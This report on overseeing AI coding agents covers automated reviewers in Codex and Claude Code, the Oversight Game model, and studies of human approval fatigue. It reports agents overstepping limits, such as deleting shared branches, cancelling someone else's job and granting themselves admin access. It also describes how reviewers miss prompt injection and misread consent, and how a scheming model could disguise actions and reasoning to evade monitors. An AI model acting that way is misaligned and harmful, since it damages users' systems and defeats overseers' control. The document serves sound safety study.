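So far this section has assumed one person watching one agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Automated classifiers, rather than people, read the messages. The paper compared customers on personal plans, customers on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI sells Codex, and all the paper's authors were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

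More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point in a given week. This figure measures peak use rather than typical use, and most users never ran that many at once. The share of personal-plan users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start of 2026 and June. Johnston and colleagues describe the heaviest users within OpenAI as people who delegate, monitor, review and coordinate several streams of work.

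Parallel work makes live monitoring much harder. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about five. A single agent therefore writes six to nine times faster than a person reads, and three agents writing at once are about 19 to 26 times faster. A person can skim, but has to split the skimming between the agents. Someone who rotates among five agents, a minute at a time, leaves each one unwatched for four minutes out of five. An agent that takes ten actions a minute would take 40 in that time.

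Answering the agents' questions takes time as well. Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep six agents busy this way, but will spend the whole day answering questions and have no time to watch the work. If the agents improve and can work for 20 minutes between questions, the same person could use the time saved to watch six agents more closely, or could run 11 agents and again have no time to watch. Better agents need less attention per task, but supervision becomes more careful only if people spend the time saved on it.

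Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at their own organisation, part of Microsoft's research arm, who regularly ran several coding agents at once, typically three. They usually started another agent because they were waiting for the first, so they spent time on a new task that they might have spent watching the first agent. They missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, lost track of which session was doing what, and struggled to resume work after an interruption. One person who ran five or six at a time reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

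The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which adds a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that shows which agent needs attention. In a test, 16 developers each did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. They said keeping track took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup.

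However, they did not report significantly more control over the agents, or more success in redirecting them. A test with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement, and both measures were self-reported. The pattern is still plausible, because a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but the developer has to read the code to know whether its work is right. Long and colleagues recommend that tools combine the overview with a quick way back to that detail. For now, a company could buy such a tool and see output rise by half or more without gaining any more control over its agents.

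### When the agent decides whether to ask

If nobody can watch an agent all the time, much depends on whether it stops when it should. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and at the same moment the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent plays, the action runs whatever the person chose. If the agent asks, the action runs if the person trusts, but a person who oversees can substitute another action or shut the system down.

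Their main theorem says that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by asking less cannot make the person worse off. The first condition is that the game is a "Markov potential game", which means that one shared function, Φ, captures every gain or loss that either side can bring about for itself by changing its own behaviour. The long-run value of the game to each side then splits in two:

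V(agent) = Φ + U₁(person's behaviour)

V(person) = Φ + U₂(agent's behaviour)

Suppose the agent stops asking in one situation and just acts. U₁ doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so any gain to the agent must come from Φ. The person gets the same gain through Φ, plus or minus any change in U₂. If asking less doesn't lower U₂, the person can't lose. To ensure this, the theorem needs a second condition, the "ask-burden" assumption, which reflects the idea that asking is a burden in itself.

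An invented case shows what happens when the conditions fail. Asking the billing company takes one minute of someone's time and always prevents a mistaken deletion. Acting without asking carries a 1% chance of a deletion that takes 500 minutes to repair, an expected loss of five minutes. An agent that fully counts the time lost either way will ask. But if training led it to count the deletion as a loss of only 50 minutes, it expects to lose half a minute by acting and a full minute by asking. It therefore acts, which leaves the company four minutes worse off on average than if it had asked.

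Real deployments don't meet these conditions automatically. A developer trains the agent for many customers at once and can't know how much a wrong deletion would harm each of them. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification, so a designer who sets the costs and penalties correctly gets the guarantee. A second theorem covers the case where both sides share one reward that penalises both safety violations and oversight. Then, of all the safe ways for the two to behave, one needs the least oversight, and neither side can improve on it by changing its behaviour alone while staying safe. But setting the penalties correctly requires knowing what counts as a violation, which is much of what the agent was supposed to ask about.

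The game also leaves out interruption. Overman and Bayati deliberately allow no override when the agent chooses to "play" (act without asking), because they want to model settings where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible. A Claude Code user at the keyboard can stop the agent by pressing a key, but a user who is running six agents or has gone to bed is closer to the person in the game, who can do nothing unless the agent asks. So the theorem is most useful for unattended runs, where the agent's questions have to replace watching.

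The researchers tested the idea in two settings. In a simple grid world, the agent learned to ask the simulated overseer when it came near lava, and the overseer learned to step in there. Once both had learned this, there were no safety violations, even though the overseer knew nothing of the goal and only picked at random among moves that avoided immediate danger. In the second setting, simulated tool-use tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, training reduced safety violations. But language models played both roles, and a model trained to oversee at the risky moments doesn't get bored or take breaks, so the result is weak evidence of how a person would do.

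### Adjusting the check-ins during use

How much people want to be involved depends a good deal on who they are. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns each user's preference as it works. The researchers first surveyed 21 experienced engineers. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up.

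Hedwig has hard constraints, such as never writing to the folder that holds production settings, which work like Claude Code's permission rules. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. Actions with high scores go ahead silently, those with middling scores go ahead with a one-line note for the user to read later, and for those with low scores Hedwig stops and asks. The model updates after every decision, so five approvals of changes to a minor file make questions about that file less likely, while three refusals elsewhere make questions there more likely. The user can also withdraw a permission that Hedwig has learned. The agent itself can also stop to ask, for instance when it has to choose between two designs.

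The middle band is an interesting compromise. It turns some approval prompts into after-the-fact review without dropping the check altogether, which suits reversible changes.

The evidence for Hedwig is thin so far. Its makers compared it with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. They invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive, trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions for each (repeated three times), and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written rules. They then used another language model to label which changes called for a check-in, which came to four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one. For the cautious developer, Hedwig checked in six times and caught all four changes, while Claude Code checked in twice and caught two. For the permissive developer, Hedwig checked in four times and Claude Code did not check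 in at all.

Shukla and colleagues argue that a missed check-in does more harm than an unnecessary one, which they estimate takes about two seconds of the developer's time. That seems low for anyone who actually reads the change, and if the developer doesn't read it, the check-in doesn't protect anyone. Hedwig also learns from approvals, so a developer who clicks "yes" without looking gives it the same signal as one who has read every line and found nothing wrong. Hedwig does record how carefully a developer reviews changes, which may help it tell the two apart, but the test with invented developers couldn't show whether it does. If it can't tell them apart, it would ask the careless developer less and less, and only the hard constraints would stay fixed.

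## The case for automated review, with people handling exceptions

A system that learns from a user's approvals can only be as careful as the user. An automated reviewer makes most of those decisions instead, and it works the same way on the thousandth action as on the first, even when nobody is watching. People handle only the actions that the reviewer blocks and that the agent can't replace with a safer alternative.

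The argument for this arrangement is that many users would otherwise approve almost every prompt or turn the prompts off, though a careful expert might catch more than the automated reviewer does. OpenAI and Anthropic both released automated reviewers for their coding agents in spring 2026, and they produced or commissioned most of the evidence that the reviewers work.

### How Codex's Auto-review works

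OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox. By default it can read files, edit them in a designated folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It needs approval for anything further, such as contacting a website or changing a file elsewhere on the computer. Auto-review sends these requests to a second model instead of the user. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

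A request goes through these steps:

1. The agent reaches the edge of the sandbox and submits the exact action it wants to take.
2. The reviewer receives the request with a condensed record of the session, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts, but rarely does.
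3. The reviewer weighs the action's likely effect against what the user wants, the environment and the security policy.
4. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user.
5. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn, the software ends the turn.

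After a refusal, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that OpenAI uses a separate model to review the agent's actions because the main agent, whose job is to finish the task, may treat the sandbox boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. They also report that, to avoid prompts, a sizable minority of people at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program outside the sandbox.

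### What happens to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which allowed 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

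With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone, or one stop every 14 actions. Auto-review cut this to three stops, or one every 3,300 actions or so. This 240-fold reduction is in line with the researchers' general claim that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with auto-review. They note that the ratio depends on the work and on how the company has set up the sandbox.

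The sandbox did not contribute to this reduction, because the 9,280 actions inside it would also have run without a prompt in manual mode. But it determines how many actions the reviewer has to judge. OpenAI advises companies to extend the sandbox slightly to cover routine work, so that the reviewer doesn't keep approving the same harmless requests.

A fall in the number of stops doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through. In a separate OpenAI test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of dangerous actions. If it did equally well here, and all seven refusals were justified, the 720 requests contained about 7.75 dangerous actions and the reviewer let 0.75 through. That is less than one in 10,000 actions, but at that rate a company whose agents took a million actions a day would let through about 75 dangerous ones daily. The true figure would be lower if some of the seven refusals were mistakes,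 and higher if real dangers are harder to recognise than test cases.

The user in OpenAI's example is asked about three of the 720 requests, and the reviewer had already flagged those three as risky. If the reviewer wrongly approved any of the 713 others, the person handling exceptions would never see the mistake. Somebody would have to check a sample of the approved actions afterwards to find such mistakes.

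### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for one of its business plans and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode sorts actions by type instead of by whether they cross a sandbox boundary. The agent can read and search files freely, and can edit files inside the project because the developer can see and undo those edits later. The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Auto mode also suspends any broad permissions the user has saved, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the agent bypass the reviewer.

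Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about an action in more detail, but only if the first flags it. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had correctly flagged. In a separate set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the share that got through rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both.

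Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to make a bad decision, and keeps hostile text in files from reaching it. But if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect the reviewer from prompt injection. In a separate comparison, Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it also saw the explanations and results. OpenAI made the opposite choice, which gives its reviewer more facts but also exposes it to more misleading text.

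| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Anything the sandbox allows | Reads, searches, edits inside the project, and calls the user has narrowly pre-approved |
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and results | User's messages and tool calls |
| Refusals that trigger a halt | Three in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn | Three in a row, or 20 in a session |
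| What happens then | The turn ends | Manual approval returns |

The limit of 20 refusals matters most in long unattended runs. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls, a run of 5,000 harmless calls would reach the limit through mistakes alone. The agent would then wait for approval from someone who might be asleep. When Claude Code runs from a script and has no way to ask anyone, it ends the process instead.

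Auto mode also has what Anthropic calls hard denies, which are categories of action the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. One example is sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own categories, but a hard deny works only if the reviewer correctly identifies what the action does.

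A permission rule doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that tells Claude Code to ask the user still applies in auto mode. The billing company could therefore require a person's approval for every call to its tool for deleting records.

Other companies have adopted similar designs. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a coding tool that runs pre-approved calls immediately and sandboxes others when it can. A reviewer handles the rest by allowing the call, having the agent try another approach, or asking the user. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak justify this design as a response to approval fatigue.

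### When the user's request counts as permission

Both reviewers consider the user's wishes when deciding what the agent may do. OpenAI's reviewer approves some risky actions if the user has explicitly requested them. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says even high-risk actions can go ahead with enough authorisation from the user. Anthropic's reviewer treats anything the agent decided by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

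The same command can therefore be acceptable in one session and not in another, even when the possible damage is the same. Suppose the billing agent tries to delete 40 invoices. If the user wrote "delete the 40 duplicates on this list", the reviewer has good grounds to allow it. If the user wrote only "stop duplicate invoices", the deletion was the agent's idea, and the reviewer should refuse.

Anthropic gives similar examples adapted from its internal records. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it also tried to delete the shared copies on the server. Another user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it chose the job with the closest name, which could have been someone else's. An agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control, which Anthropic says auto mode caught.

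A better understanding of the user reduces human review. If the user has clearly asked for a deletion, the agent can carry it out without asking again. But the automated reviewer needs evidence of what the user wants. Because auto mode discourages clarifying questions, a vague request may stay vague, and the reviewer then has to block useful work or guess what the user meant.

A clear request also doesn't prove that the user has the right to make it. An employee might explicitly tell an agent to delete another department's records. Anthropic's hard denies and OpenAI's limits on overriding refusals let a company prevent individual users from authorising some actions.

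### When the reviewer misreads the request

The main weakness of Anthropic's reviewer seems to be misjudging consent. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined from the set of 52, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

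If the reviewer reads a request too narrowly, the agent has to spend some time looking for another approach or ask the user. If the reviewer reads it too broadly, it may let the billing agent delete genuine invoices, and the company may not find out until a customer complains.

A second model also gives less protection when a request is ambiguous than when the agent ignores a clear one. The agent and the reviewer read the same sentence, so both may misunderstand it in the same way. If the user wrote "clean up the duplicates" and meant the duplicate entries in a report, both models could take it to mean the invoices themselves. The user knows which they meant and would spot the mistake in an approval prompt if they read it.

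User consent becomes harder to trace when an agent passes work to other agents. The first agent's instructions look like the user's own to a reviewer watching the second agent. Anthropic therefore also checks the task at handover, when the reviewer can still see whether the user asked for it.

### What the companies measured

OpenAI tested how often its automated reviewer blocks acceptable requests and how often it stops dangerous ones. For the first test, Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer requests that OpenAI's staff had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what people would allow. But if staff had approved some bad requests, the test would have counted the reviewer's approval of those requests as a success.

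Dangerous actions are rare in the company's own traffic, so the researchers used synthetic cases for the second test. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to transfer data it shouldn't, weaken security or do something irreversible. The researchers don't report how many cases they used, and the result may not carry over to mistakes nobody thought to simulate. They also found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risk and the user's intent, so reviewers may improve along with the agents they check.

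The reviewer missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real cases, but a sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any action that nobody noticed. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the reviewer missed 5.7%. These results date from March, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. In a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

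The evidence closest to everyday use comes from May and June 2026. Anthropic analysed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how serious any harm was, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7 for harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level tested.

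This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic's guide recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will involve more valuable systems and more chances to damage them, regardless of how well the prompts work.

The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and Anthropic's systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 260 in auto mode. Then 6.3% of the first group and 2.4% of the second would each be about six harmful sessions, and neither mode would be safer overall. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in either mode, so the real numbers could just as easily favour auto mode more strongly than the percentages suggest.

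Using a model as the grader may also bias the comparison. The reviewer's most common mistake is finding consent where the user gave none. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will count the resulting harm as something the user asked for and leave it out of the 2.4%. People could measure this effect by grading a random sample of the sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

### Attacks, deception and the lack of a guarantee

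Although Willison prefers auto mode to constant prompts, he objects that it still lets some dangerous actions through, including 11% of those in Anthropic's experiment. A filter that is usually right may still miss a particular dangerous action. This matters most for prompt injection, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

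Two outside organisations have worked with Anthropic to test auto mode. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, ran synthetic attacks against it, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the reviewer. The reviewer then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. The attacks counted included some that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that the reviewer had improved on more than the specific examples it was shown. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in normal use.

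Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested prompt injection in both companies' products. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap seems to come from the underlying models. With all permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had few attacks left to block. Auto-review made a much bigger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

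The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. Even if no attempt succeeds in any of the 72 scenarios, the true success rate across similar scenarios could be as high as about 4%.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide certainty. They also warn that it doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage through actions inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't review.

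Both companies respond by treating the reviewer as one safeguard among several. OpenAI's internal set-up also limits which websites Codex can contact, enforces settings that employees can't change, and logs what the agent does. Another model analyzes security alerts for the security team. To guard against deception, both companies point to monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which could reveal a bad motive behind an innocent-looking action. If the reasoning looked innocent too, the reviewer could still stop a harmful action, but a model that disguised both its reasoning and its actions might get past both checks.

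These extra safeguards answer part of Willison's objection, since a sandbox that can't reach the payment system prevents bad payments however well the reviewer performs. Companies can also use automated review while limiting what an agent can access, as he prefers. But they may connect agents to more tools because they trust the reviewer to catch mistakes, which would replace a firm limit with a check that sometimes fails.

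Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### Automated approval in December 2026

By December 2026, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode in both the terminal and the code editor VS Code, unless the user or their organisation chose otherwise. In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, which extends automated review beyond programming. The August article announcing the first default change still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

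The 90.3% figure may no longer describe the OpenAI reviewer people use. The version tested in April used GPT-5.4 Thinking, and there is now a new version of Auto-review. Vaughan (2026) also wrote in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, a post on a personal blog about Codex, that OpenAI would deprecate GPT-5.4 on 31 August for people who sign in to Codex through ChatGPT.

Anthropic has begun to automate the approval of finished work too. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes agents, released in beta in November, that review pull requests, fix problems and approve routine changes. Each team writes a policy specifying which changes need a person's approval. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the approval agent in observe-only mode.

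Anthropic's Claude Code team already works in a similar way, according to @IT, a Japanese technology site that summarised a company post from October. One model sorts each change by risk. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks, while medium-risk changes need approval from one person and high-risk changes from two. A second model can send a change to a person even if the first did not. The team aims for most changes to involve no more than one person, who may be the author.

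Under this arrangement, people see high-risk changes even if the automated reviewer has found nothing wrong, so they can catch problems it missed. They couldn't do this if they saw only the actions it refused. The arrangement works only if the models sort changes correctly, since a dangerous change labelled low-risk could still go through without anyone reading it.

Anthropic says the number of changes the team merged more than doubled between June and September, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, a team that once merged 100 changes and reversed ten would now merge 200 and reverse 12. Each change would be less likely to need reversing, but the team would have two more faulty changes to find and undo.

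## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Supporters of human approval assume that people have a fair chance of stopping a dangerous action when they see one, while supporters of automated review expect most people to click "yes" regardless. The largest test so far strongly supports the second view, although the company that ran it was defending its own product. People did better under some conditions in smaller studies, which also help explain what people miss.

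### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

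The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer caught 800 commands the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 the reviewer missed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
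| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Adding the testers would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped by about 0.6 percentage points.

The testers were also worst at catching the commands that the reviewer let through, where a second check would have been most useful. They refused only 5% of these (6 of 116), compared with 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked harmless to both, so a person is a weaker backup than the overall detection rate suggests.

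Detection also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest. Fatigue also can't explain why testers who had answered few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts of the same kind might not raise detection much above 17%.

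The study's design raises larger doubts than chance, which could shift either headline figure by only about two percentage points with over a thousand testers. Testers had no stake in the code and lost nothing by approving a deletion in a throwaway environment, so an engineer looking at their own company's billing records might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command swapped in from outside the task may be easier to spot than an agent's real mistake, which usually has some connection to the work.

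Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether some people catch dangerous commands more reliably than others. Everyone might catch about one in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could find those people and send them the important approvals.

Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. In ordinary use, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. The populations differ, but the testers' 13.6% is well above that rate, which suggests that some testers recognised the danger. The 5% after 50 prompts is only slightly above it.

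### A test in which people did better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Some of these were overreach, meaning that the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The experiment compared approving each action, leaving routine actions to an automated reviewer, and writing four rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment had 113 participants.

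People who approved each action refused 60% of the overreach they saw, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's test. The simulated day was short, and seven of its 18 actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones. Someone who has just seen two bad requests has good reason to read the next one. Real agents rarely make bad requests that often, so 60% is probably too high an estimate for everyday use.

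The results for the other two groups are less encouraging. In the group with an automated reviewer, the prompts work out to seven overreach actions per person, so the reviewer seems to have sent every one of them to people for approval. People still approved 46% of them. This suggests that if people handle only the exceptions, as some propose, they will approve many of those too. Some of the approvals may have reflected disagreement with the researchers about what counted as overreach.

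People who wrote their own rules approved 67% of the overreach that reached them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the rate for people who approved each action, because rule-writers saw only the actions their rules told the software to ask about. But in the initial randomised sample of 94 people, rule-writers also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). Salerno and colleagues note that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. Perhaps writing the rules also made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test that.

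### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably harmless. The rise could mean users have become less careful, or the agent now proposes fewer bad commands.

These explanations can't be distinguished by approval rate alone, because the rate depends on how many prompts deserve a refusal. In OpenAI's snapshot of its internal use, the automated reviewer refused about 1% of requests. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfectly attentive user would refuse those ten and approve 99%, which is higher than the real approval rate. A user who refused 30 prompts at random would approve 97% and usually miss all ten dangerous ones.

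The 39% rejection rate for plans also doesn't show that users reject the plans they should, since they might still approve a dangerous plan that reads well.

To tell whether people approve requests because they aren't paying attention or because the requests are harmless, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous and compare how often people refused those with how often they refused the rest. Response times would also help, since someone who approves a 40-word command in half a second can't have read it. Researchers could also ask people, a minute after they approve a request, what they allowed.

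People's settings are better evidence that they find the prompts not worth answering. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Among people who used it in a terminal, 49.5% had written a rule that allowed certain shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice also lets the agent run any command. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all terminal users, in which case about 48% of terminal users have such broad permissions, or only of those with a rule, in which case about 24% do.

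Some of these users may work in a sandbox, where a prompt adds little, but others do come to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told the user enough to decide (a few reports fell into both groups). Many of these failures therefore happened without anyone looking at a prompt. The counts can't show how much safer prompts make people, because nobody files a report when a prompt prevents damage.

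### What people say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee said that reading everything defeated the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

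Almost half of users say they read their prompts carefully, yet Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. This suggests that people overestimate how carefully they read, or that careful reading often isn't enough to catch a dangerous command. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people in different settings.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be more careful when approving their agents' actions. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review wouldn't reveal what these approvals had allowed, because an agent can read a password file or delete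 a database without leaving a trace in the code.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't show causation, but it gives little support for the idea that telling staff about past accidents would make them review actions more carefully.

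### When people look and still miss the problem

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's finished code. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent on six short Python tasks while smart glasses tracked their gaze and a watch recorded physiological signals. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

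Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required tests, but the extra work was often a generic check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own work. They investigated a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they didn't see what the evidence meant.

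One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider what could be wrong with this particular program. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

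Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a silent defect, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had. Neither gaze nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the people who were about to miss a defect. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of that difference must be the time spent on the repair itself. Participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate more careful reviewers as less engaged.

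A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers call the result suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure. If it holds up, it is a problem for anyone supervising a reliable agent, because almost every approval prompt follows a long run of correct actions.

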